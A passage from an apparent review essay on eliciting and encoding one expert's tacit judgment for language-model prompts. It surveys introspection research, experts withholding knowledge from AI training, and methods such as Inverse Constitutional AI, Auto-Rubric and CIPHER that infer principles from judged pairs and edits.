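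Zou and Xu suggest that the scale may have given credit for a technical term that hides an assumption, that Xu may be unusually explicit when writing, or that neither of them had trained in this kind of questioning. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because it involved only one pair of people, who were also the authors. They also didn't train a model on the samples in this study, so it doesn't show whether natural-sounding reasoning is more useful to a model than the denser kind. The 20 conversations took about three hours, which is short enough for others to try the method.

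In a more ambitious project, *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a profile of one researcher's taste and let a team of AI agents consult it while running experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. The researcher stated 12 of the profile's 54 entries directly. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for gaps in the profile and asked about them. A filter removed superficial questions, such as which software the researcher likes. Each entry records a belief, the reason for it and a confidence level. One of the researcher's firmest beliefs is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

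To see what the profile contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system with it and without it. The best robot controller trained with the profile scored 88.5 out of 100 and the best one trained without it scored 91.0. With the profile, the agents did explore one approach that the others never touched, which was to adjust a finished controller while it runs. The profile lists this as one of four places to look for improvements, and a filter of this kind produced the highest score of all, 92.4. (The agents picked its setting by looking at the test results, so that score is somewhat flattering.)

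So the interviews changed where the agents looked but didn't clearly improve the results. Even this is uncertain, because a different researcher supervised each run, and the instructions both teams received already contained much of the same taste. More importantly for anyone who wants to copy an expert, the experiment measured how well robots avoid obstacles, not whether the profile answers as the researcher would have.

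### Explaining choices that nobody made

People often give reasons for their choices that cannot be the real ones. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

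Nisbett and Wilson concluded from another study that people who explain themselves often fall back on common-sense theories about what ought to matter. Students read about a job applicant and judged her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied details of the description, including whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each detail affected the judgments. The students' own estimates of these effects were mostly wrong, except for intelligence. Their estimates closely matched the guesses of other people who had never read the file and were just asked what would influence someone.

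An interviewer can borrow this design by asking a colleague who hasn't read the editor's explanations to look at the same pairs, with her choices marked, and write down the likely reasons. If the two lists match, her explanations may be no more than what any editor would say. They could still be true, but they are worth testing before they go into a prompt, since the web designers agreed with each other and still picked the wrong page half the time.

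In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of these cases, or about a quarter counting those who said later that something had been odd. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to something that only the wrong photograph showed. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Their explanations of the swapped photographs were about as confident and detailed as their explanations of real choices.

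This effect, which they named choice blindness, is a problem for anyone who asks "why A over B?" an hour after the choice. It also raises some doubt about the profile Zhang and colleagues built. To protect the researcher's privacy, the interviews used draft answers in the voice of a persona with an invented life story, and the researcher approved or edited each one. If people will defend a face they rejected a minute ago, their approval of a well-written draft answer is fairly weak evidence that it describes how they think.

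Giving reasons can also change the judgment. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Writing reasons presumably drew their attention to whatever was easy to describe, such as lumps, and they adjusted their ratings to fit. The groups were small, but the difference was large, and a second study on choosing university courses had a similar result.

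### Does this apply to experts?

Ericsson and Simon argued in reply that Nisbett and Wilson's experiments ask people for information they never had. A shopper sees one row of stockings once, but an effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. When people are asked "why?" afterwards, they give a theory. They don't need a theory about causes to say their thoughts aloud as they occur.

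Later evidence supports this distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies comparing people who talked while working with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud slowed people down but had practically no effect on how well they did. Asking them to describe or explain what they were doing did affect their performance, usually for the better. Most of these tasks had right answers, and stopping to explain helps people catch mistakes in such tasks. But an interviewer who wants to record the editor's usual judgment doesn't want the questions to change it, even for the better.

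How you ask people about a choice matters even after they have made it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph trick, but in some trials an interviewer first took people back through the moment of choosing and asked where they had looked and what had happened next. People then noticed the swap 80% of the time, compared with 33% without the interview. This is one small study, but it suggests that asking "what did you notice first?" gets closer to the actual choice than asking "why?", which fits well with the timeline in Klein's method.

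Shoppers and students have no special skill at judging stockings or faces, whereas an editor has spent decades judging drafts. In a study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989), explaining their attitudes to political candidates changed people's views if they knew little about the candidates, but not if they knew a lot. Melcher and Schooler (1996) found a more complicated pattern with wine. People tasted a red wine, either described it or did something unrelated, and then tried to pick it out from several others. Describing the wine made regular wine drinkers worse at recognising it, but not trained tasters or people who hardly drank wine.

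Melcher and Schooler's explanation is that describing a taste does harm when someone's palate is much better than their vocabulary. The regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe, whereas the trained tasters had learned words to match. If that is right, seniority alone won't protect an editor. She also needs to have found words for what she sees, as she would after years of teaching junior writers. An editor who has always just fixed the copy herself is like the regular drinkers, and hers is the judgment a company would most like to write down.

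Experience may even make self-knowledge worse. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, and compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their ratings of shares. The longer a broker had been in the business, the less accurate the answers tended to be. With 13 brokers, the study is only weak evidence, but Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict this result if practice makes judgments automatic.

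The interviewer should still ask for reasons, but the editor should make her choices in silence and explain them only after they are recorded. If she thinks aloud, she should do it on a separate batch of drafts. The interviewer should not ask about the held-out judgments until the test is over, because an editor who has just convinced herself of a theory about anecdotes may start choosing drafts to fit it.

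### Experts who would rather not say

An expert may also know her reasons but keep them to herself. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reported that workers were withholding knowledge from colleagues because they feared that companies would use it to train AI. In a survey of 4,000 office workers by the consultancy Adaptavist, 35% said they guarded knowledge to protect their jobs (*AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds*, Workplace Journal, 2025). But people guarded knowledge long before language models, and a survey like this can't show how much more they do so because of AI.

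The best evidence on whether workers will share their knowledge comes from an experiment in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), in which 1,039 American workers watched one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one of the videos explained that companies can train AI on records of people doing their jobs. Workers who saw that video scored 35% higher on a measure of unwillingness to share what they know with their employer, for example by documenting their work or giving a recorded demonstration.

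Those answers were hypothetical, but Cullen and colleagues also gave participants a real decision. The participants earned money by answering surveys, and the researchers asked to use their answers to train an AI that could answer surveys in their place. The video reduced agreement by only about 3%, which is barely distinguishable from chance. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a later version of the work that found a much bigger effect. In that version, 971 participants could sell their past survey data for a $10 bonus. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. So people do withhold, at least when they can see what they are giving away, but how much they withhold seems to depend heavily on what they have to hand over.

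Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to an expert interview. They asked 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources to handle a realistic case, write down their reasoning and answer questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then condensed this into reusable instructions, and the participants decided whether their organisation could keep them. Thirty of 31 agreed when other people would use the material, compared with 23 of 30 when AI systems would. The gap was widest for written reasoning, which 87% released to people and 67% to AI, though that difference could be chance. The participants were not senior experts, and they were deciding about an hour's work on an invented case. Someone with thirty years of experience has more to lose by sharing their expertise, but may also be harder to replace.

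Cullen and colleagues think it is rational for workers to hold back what they know. An employer can't see what a worker knows, so it can't write a contract that demands all of it, and whatever she reveals this year weakens her position when she negotiates next year's pay. Most of the workers surveyed wanted the right to sell their own data, but in the paper's model this could backfire. If two editors know much the same things, the company needs only one of them to sell, so competition between them pushes the price down, in the extreme case to zero. The two researchers whose tastes overlapped by 80% or 90% would be in a poor position to bargain separately, a problem they could solve by bargaining together.

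*Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, is more optimistic about the experts' position. It describes how the investment firm Bridgewater tried to use AI to pick out relevant news and documents. General models got about half of the cases right, and better prompts didn't help. A smaller model that the firm fine-tuned with its own experts' help got about 85% right. The column argues that if companies need this kind of active help, experienced staff have more leverage than they might expect, and workplaces where nobody trusts the management will struggle.

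It is very hard to tell during an interview whether an expert is withholding her reasons. An editor might say "It just feels thin" because she can't explain her judgment or because she would rather not. In either case, pressing her harder is likely to make her invent a reason to be polite. Choices are harder to fake than reasons, because an editor who wanted to mislead would have to pick the worse draft repeatedly, and remember to pick it again when the same pair came back. Offering experts better terms probably helps. The people in Song and colleagues' study expected to share more if they got credit and could correct, restrict or withdraw their material later.

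A company may be tempted not to ask an editor anything, since it often already has years of the editor's decisions on file. As Cullen and colleagues point out, American employees generally have no explicit legal rights over the data their work produces.

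## Extracting rules from work an expert has already judged

An editor's past decisions show what she chose but not why. A language model can propose reasons for them without taking up any of her time. Because the model inferred these reasons, she may not recognise them.

The main difficulty is that many explanations fit each choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet, although both explanations fit the choice equally well. A statistical model fitted to choices lacks this common sense, but language models have absorbed much of it from their training text. Most methods of extracting rules therefore have a language model suggest plausible reasons, then check them against the expert's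 verdicts.

### From judged pairs to a list of principles

The method that most later work builds on comes from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024). A constitution in this sense is a list of principles. Anthropic's constitutional AI starts from a list that people have written and uses it to train a model. The inverse starts from people's choices and works back to a list that would reproduce them. It has five steps:

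1. **Propose.** The program shows a language model one pair of texts, with the preferred one marked, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair, using two differently worded requests.
2. **Cluster.** Many pairs produce nearly the same principle. The program turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into groups.
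3. **Remove duplicates.** It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, without seeing the expert's choice. It answers that the principle favours the first text, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help, and principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top few.

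Findeis and colleagues check the finished list by giving it to an LLM judge and counting how many of the original choices the judge reproduces. The last two steps matter most. Without them, the results got worse on every dataset, and the judge did no better than guessing on reversed preferences.

One of their datasets contains 648 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. The principles didn't make GPT-4o a better judge, because it already agreed with most people's choices. The researchers then reversed every verdict, as if the choices came from someone with the opposite taste. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed verdicts when it simply picked the better answer, and 66% when it followed the extracted principles. Using five times as many pairs gave a similar result. So a few sentences can override much of a model's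 own taste, which is encouraging for an editor with unusual views. An editor with conventional taste might see no gain in accuracy, but she would at least get a list she can read and correct.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote "personal constitutions" of three principles each for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each list helped predict its own user's choices but not the other user's. However, the two users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested each list on the same choices they had extracted it from. A rule that has nothing to do with a user's taste and is right half the time will still match at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time, so a program that tries a hundred such rules will find, on average, about two that look excellent.

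### When principles disagree

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes each principle by its coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs on which it favours the text the person chose. If a principle applies to 40 pairs out of 100 and favours the chosen text in 30 of them, its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 75%.

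Ranking principles by right answers minus wrong ones combines coverage, the share of pairs a principle applies to, with accuracy, the share of those pairs it gets right. This can put a broad, weak principle above a narrow, reliable one. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. A principle that favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" had 97% coverage and 58% accuracy, while one that favours numbered lists had 18% coverage and 72% accuracy. For every hundred pairs, the length principle is right on 56 and wrong on 41, a net score of 15. The list principle is right on 13 and wrong on 5, a net score of 8. The length principle therefore ranks well above the list principle, although its accuracy is only slightly better than chance.

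A bigger problem appears when several principles apply to the same pair. Suppose a program has extracted three principles from an editor's past choices and applies them to two new drafts:

| Principle | Accuracy | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the draft that opens with its main finding | 60% | A |
| Prefer the shorter draft | 65% | A |
| Prefer the draft with a detail that only reporting could supply | 80% | B |

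By majority vote, A wins two to one. Under a priority order, in which the most accurate principle that applies decides, B wins. A third method converts each principle's accuracy into odds and multiplies the odds of those that agree. The two principles that favor A are 60% and 65% accurate, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and about 1.9 to 1, or about 2.8 to 1 combined. The third principle is 80% accurate, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for B, so B wins. If it were only 70% accurate, its odds would be about 2.3 to 1 and A would win, although the priority order would still pick B. Multiplying the odds assumes that the principles err independently. Shorter drafts probably reach their main finding sooner, so the two votes for A may partly count the same evidence twice.

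The three sentences don't settle which of these methods to use. Anyone who pastes them into a prompt leaves that decision to the language model, which may use a different method each time or none of the three. This is the central argument of Clifford and colleagues, who say that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule.

To measure how much the method of combining principles matters, researchers used six language models to extract principles from three datasets, then combined the same 30 principles in different ways. An LLM judge that read the list and a simple majority vote picked the same answer only 73% of the time.

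Clifford and colleagues then tried to improve the principles with a variant of the method, ICAI+. The program tries out each new principle on up to 100 judged pairs, and drops it early if it hardly ever applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If its accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, a language model looks at some pairs where the principle worked and some where it failed, and rewrites it. One of the original lists included a preference for "more specific hashtags". The refined principles are broader and often come with exceptions, such as favouring concrete details except when the user has asked for a short answer. Refinement raised the agreement between the LLM judge and majority vote to 78%. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each way of combining the principles predicted:

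| Way of combining principles | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority order | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the LLM judge was about four points more accurate than majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suspect that it filled gaps in a poor list with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy had little to do with the list. With the refined principles, the judge was only one point more accurate, and majority vote has the advantage that anyone can check the count.

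The decision tree, a kind of flowchart, did worst. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of *d* principles. For 29 principles that is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. A flowchart small enough for an editor to read has to rely on a few principles, so it can't add up many weak signals.

Different models also read the same principle differently. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair 83% of the time. When both thought it applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, or 73% with refined principles. A single model judging the same principles twice gave the same answer 81% of the time. Much of this gap comes from weaker models, since DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other on 78% to 80% of votes, though these stronger models may also be more consistent with themselves than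 the 81% average. None of the six models is recent, so current ones may agree more closely. Still, an editor who approves a principle after watching one model apply it should check it again if the company switches to another.

Even with refined principles, the best method predicted only about 65% of held-out choices. All three datasets come from crowds, PRISM alone from 1,396 people, so a principle that fits one person may not fit another. A single consistent editor may be easier to predict, but she will probably supply fewer judgments than the 520 to 800 pairs available for extracting each list of principles. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

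If the editor is willing to judge a few more drafts, an interviewer can look for pairs where her principles lead to different choices and ask which draft she prefers. If she keeps choosing the draft with the reported detail even though it is longer, the interviewer can add "even if this makes the draft longer" to the principle about detail.

### Rules that fit by luck

A language model that explains one choice at a time can produce very narrow rules. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the method for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one of the resulting principles was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). The later steps select from the proposed principles without rewriting them, so they can't improve a bad rule.

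Henneking and Beger changed the method by asking the model for more general principles and by taking the principle nearest each group's centre instead of picking one at random. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs first and asked for principles that would explain three pairs at once. On pairs where one answer had a much higher rating than the other, the second version raised accuracy from 71% to 76%. On ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, where the differences were subtle, accuracy rose only from 60.65% to 60.75%. A judge given irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same ordinary pairs, so the extracted principles added only about four points. An editor's principles can easily be tested the same way, and if they do no better than irrelevant ones, the judge is relying on its own preferences.

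In another test, Henneking and Beger included each answer's rating when they asked the model for principles. This raised accuracy on the widely separated pairs from 73.8% to 76.8%. The result suggests that when an expert makes choices instead of giving ratings, it is worth taking an extra second to record whether each choice was clear or close.

Narrow rules are dangerous because they look accurate. In one run by Clifford and colleagues, half of the selected principles each applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs, and the median accuracy was 100%. Across all their runs, a majority vote of the original principles reproduced on average 69.5% of the choices used to select them, but only 60.7% of held-out choices.

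Suppose a rule applies to five pairs and is right on all five. One of those pairs is usually the one that inspired the rule, which it was bound to fit, so a rule no better than a coin flip would get this result one time in 16, not one in 32. Among a hundred such rules, about six would look perfect by luck. It is therefore sensible to leave out the original pair when counting a rule's successes. The 10% minimum for relevance does little to prevent these lucky results in a small set, because 10% of 40 judgments is only four pairs.

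More data won't remove every misleading rule. An editor who likes well-reported articles may often pick the longer draft, because reporting takes up space. The rule "prefer the longer draft" will then be right on many new pairs too, but a model that follows it will pad its writing. If the three best proposals a researcher saw all used the same technique, a model may conclude that the researcher likes the technique. That rule will work until a poor proposal uses it. One of the models in the TASTE study took this kind of shortcut with synthetic data.

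Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with people's choices and may not be the reasons behind them, and their software displays this warning whenever it produces a list. Very different lists can also predict choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two models extract principles from the same PRISM conversations. DeepSeek's list included showing understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o mini's included giving practical advice on managing cash flow. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer one over the other.

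Pairs of drafts that differ only in length would show whether length or reporting drives the editor's choices, but it may be quicker to ask her first. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that asks people about their preferences after every choice. A language model first argues for both sides of many sample pairs, and the system condenses the arguments into about ten named qualities, such as emotional depth in films. When someone chooses a film, the system shows what the choice seems to reveal about their preferences for these qualities, in plain words from "prefer to skip" to "love". The person can then confirm or correct them. In two experiments, with 450 people judging everyday moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections improved predictions of the same people's later choices. But an editor's corrections might be less reliable than theirs if her judgment is largely tacit.

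### Checking, compressing and describing first

Auto-Rubric, a method from *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), tries to repair a rule that fails, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI discards it. A model writes a short rubric to explain one choice between two texts, and a judge uses the rubric to compare them. If the judge picks the wrong text, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times.

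The program then compresses the collection, because many rubrics overlap. It chooses rules that are as different from each other as possible, using a measure called the coding rate:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Here *m* is the number of rules, each column of *E* is the embedding of one rule, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose every embedding has length 1. A single rule gives C = ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. Adding a completely unrelated rule raises this to ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. The program keeps adding whichever rule raises C the most, and stops when new rules no longer help. It stopped after 70 judged pairs, with about 60 rules. A language model then organised these under five headings.

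Each part helped a little. On one benchmark, choosing rules by coding rate did 3.2 points better than choosing them at random, and the headings added 1.1 points. With a small judge model, Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric was only slightly better than Inverse Constitutional AI. Averaged over four benchmarks, that judge scored 81.84% without rules, 84.45% with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI and 84.60% with Auto-Rubric. With two stronger judges, Auto-Rubric's lead was one to three points.

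The program checks each rubric only on the pair it came from, and the coding rate favors rules that differ from the others, whether or not they are right. A rule about hot sauce could pass the check and still score well on coding rate. Testing every rule on other pairs, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, would catch it.

One expert could judge 70 pairs in an afternoon or two, but the experiment doesn't show that this many judgments can capture an editor's taste. Rubrics drawn from GPT-4's scores worked almost as well as rubrics drawn from people's choices (84.42% against 84.60%), so the benchmarks seem to measure qualities that most people and models already agree on, such as accuracy and clarity. Those are presumably easier to find than whatever is particular to one editor. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same cycle of writing, checking and revising to pictures, and reports gains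 of 1.7 to 6.3 points over the same judges without rubrics. Its tests also used general human preferences rather than one expert's.

Another way to get better rules is to examine each text closely before explaining the choice. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that a model asked for reasons immediately tends to give generic ones. In their system, a model first profiles each text separately. It identifies the qualities that matter for the task, assesses the text on each, and quotes the passage that supports its assessment. A model then compares the two profiles and writes a few rules, which the system keeps only if a judge following them picks the known winner. On average over three benchmarks, a judge scored 76.4% without rules, 79.0% with rules written in a single step and 85.8% with rules based on profiles.

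One of their examples shows how this can counter a judge's preference for longer answers. A user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The first answer is a single complete sentence, and the second is a long report with headings that breaks off in the middle of a bullet point. Without rules, the judge prefers the report and praises its depth. The system's first rule for this pair is that the summary must not stop mid-sentence, and the judge then picks the short answer.

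However, CDRRM writes new rules for every pair, using a model that Liu and colleagues trained on 3,000 examples. This works for scoring text, but it leaves no lasting list for an editor to read and correct. A company could more easily borrow the profiles, by having a model describe both drafts, with quotations, before it is told which one the editor chose. That would make it harder for the model to slant its descriptions to fit her choice.

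### Finding the differences without the verdicts

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, take this separation further by finding the differences between texts without using anyone's choices. They subtract the embedding of one answer from the embedding of the other to get a list of numbers describing how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time, then finds patterns in these lists. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

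The features start out as unlabelled numbers. A language model reads the five pairs in which a feature is strong and names what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values. They bring in people's choices only after this check. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in length stays the same. This prevents a feature from looking important just because longer answers tend to have it, though it doesn't rule out other hidden causes.

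The features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some had surprisingly strong effects. In one dataset, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Where people had written down their reasons, at least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

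Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which concern qualities that differ within its pairs, and its expressed preferences, which are the qualities people favoured. The distinction applies to any archive of judgments. If both drafts in every pair are well sourced, the editor's choices can't show how much she cares about sourcing, however many she makes. A company can check the pairs for such gaps before she judges any of them.

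The first step doesn't need verdicts, so a company could learn features from thousands of drafts its editor has never compared, and use her judgments only to find out which features matter. Estimating 32 separate weights would still take around 500 judgments by Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue. With fewer, it would be safer to pick a handful of features in advance. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions with only a few judgments per person by learning individual weights for selected features that were matters of taste.

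### Learning from corrections

A draft and an editor's correction of it also form a judged pair. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that learns from such pairs. In the paper's general framework, PRELUDE, the assistant writes a draft, sees how the user edits it, and uses a written description of the user's preference to do better next time. The aim is to minimize total editing, measured by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

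Their algorithm, CIPHER, assumes that people want different things from different documents. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, concise". CIPHER stores this with an embedding of the user's document. For a new document, it retrieves the preferences stored with the one or five most similar past documents. If there are five, a language model merges them into one description. The description then goes into the prompt for the new draft. If the user changes almost nothing in that draft, CIPHER stores the same description again, since it evidently worked.

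Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 documents for each of two tasks, writing summaries and writing emails from notes. The table shows the total amount of editing in tokens:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, revised continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five most relevant past edits placed in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
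| CIPHER, using five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference placed in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and about two-thirds for emails, and a version with a different embedding reduced email editing by 73%. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing. This makes sense, because the user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a playful story for news articles, and a compromise suits neither. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with an editor who likes anecdotes only in profiles, so each rule drawn from her edits should be labeled with the kind of article it came from.

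The results depend heavily on the simulated user, GPT-4, which followed a hidden preference that the researchers had written as a list of phrases, for example "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A model could put these preferences into words because the researchers had already done so. An editor who reworks a paragraph because it condescends to the reader gives the model much less from which to infer the preference. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a small sample of summaries, but told them which preference to follow. These people changed 211 tokens on average in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in summaries written with the true preference.

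Counting changed tokens is also a crude way to measure an edit's value. Deleting the word "not" changes only one token but may save the publication from a lawsuit, while turning a paragraph into a list can change a hundred and make little difference.

Old edits are especially likely to produce misleading rules about length, because editors mostly cut and the edited version is always the preferred one. If an editor shortened 90% of the drafts in her archive, "prefer the shorter version" will be right for 90% of the pairs of drafts and edits, and no rule about substance is likely to beat it. But a model that follows this rule will cut sentences she would have kept. It is more useful to split each edit into separate changes and look for what the deleted sentences have in common that the sentences she kept around them do not. Perhaps most of them repeated the previous sentence or only introduced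 the next one, and a writer can act on either pattern.

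## Stated reasons compared with inferred reasons

An editor can end up with two lists of rules, one she helped write through interviews and one a language model inferred from her past edits. The lists will overlap, but where they differ, someone has to decide which one goes into the prompt. Cho and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far and concluded that the model's list is better, but their results support a narrower claim.

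### Four teachers against 320 conversations

The stated reasons came from earlier work on maths tutoring. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues wanted to help inexperienced online tutors respond to children's mistakes. They worked for several months with four maths teachers, each with at least six years' experience. Two of the teachers rewrote novices' replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The resulting framework has three steps, each with a menu of options. The tutor decides what kind of error the student made (such as a guess or a careless slip), chooses a strategy (such as giving a hint) and identifies the purpose of that strategy. The other two teachers then used the framework without difficulty.

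The project also recorded what experts do, in 700 excerpts from real tutoring sessions, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. In one, a child says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, as many as it could read at once, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. A typical result had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and finish with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one version with exactly three steps, like the teachers' framework, and another without seeing any conversations.

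In the first test of the guidance, GPT-4o used it to reply to students' mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
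|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Three-step framework from the interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Three steps drawn from the conversations | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Free-form steps drawn from the conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guidance beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies. When novices wrote them, it narrowed their gap to the experts by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Novices using the free-form guidance scored about the same as the experts, though the true gap could plausibly be more than half a point in either direction. Limiting the guidance to three steps lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.09 points and, for novices, eliminated the guidance's advantage over the framework. So it is probably better to leave the number of rules up to the model.

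### Most of the gain was in caring

The 0.246 points are the average of three differences: 0.448 for caring, 0.170 for usefulness and 0.119 for sounding human. The difference in usefulness could be due to chance. Among novices, the difference was 0.818 for caring but only about 0.2 for usefulness, which could easily be due to chance too.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the guidance. The free-form guidance tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which anyone can do. In the interview framework, "encourage the student" is one of ten named strategies that tutors can choose from. About 60% of the replies written with the free-form guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the guidance that GPT-4o wrote without using conversations.

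They see the overall result as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But teachers can put "acknowledge the student's effort" into words. They were originally asked to make the replies more useful and caring, and Wang and colleagues repeated that instruction in every prompt they gave a model, so the framework didn't need to mention it. Cho and colleagues used the framework without the instruction. Adding one sentence about kindness might recover much of the difference, though they didn't test this. If adding it worked, that would suggest that written guidance tends to leave out what everyone involved took for granted, which is a real weakness of interviews but fairly easy to fix.

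Another of their tests suggests that the interviews did capture something about teaching maths. They gave GPT-4o general advice from two university websites on correcting students positively and handling wrong answers. This advice scored about as well as the free-form guidance overall and at least as well on caring, but it scored 0.40 or 0.60 points lower on usefulness, depending on the website. The interview framework scored only 0.17 points lower on usefulness than the free-form guidance, which implies that it was more useful than the advice from either website.

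It is less clear how much GPT-4o learned from reading experts' conversations. The guidance it wrote without any conversations scored within 0.04 points of the interview framework, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.15. Either the teachers' months of work added little to what GPT-4o could already write about teaching, or the framework left out much of what they had said. The guidance GPT-4o wrote after reading the conversations scored 0.28 points higher than the guidance it wrote without them.

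This last gain didn't clearly hold up with other models. Cho and colleagues repeated the first test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the free-form guidance beat the framework both times. But neither model did detectably better with guidance drawn from conversations than with guidance it had written without them. The Claude models may already have learned more about teaching than GPT-4o had. Their training data may also have included the tutoring conversations, which had been public for over a year by then, whereas GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before the conversations were released. Neither explanation would apply to an editor whose standards appear nowhere on the internet, so her archive could matter more than the tutoring conversations did.

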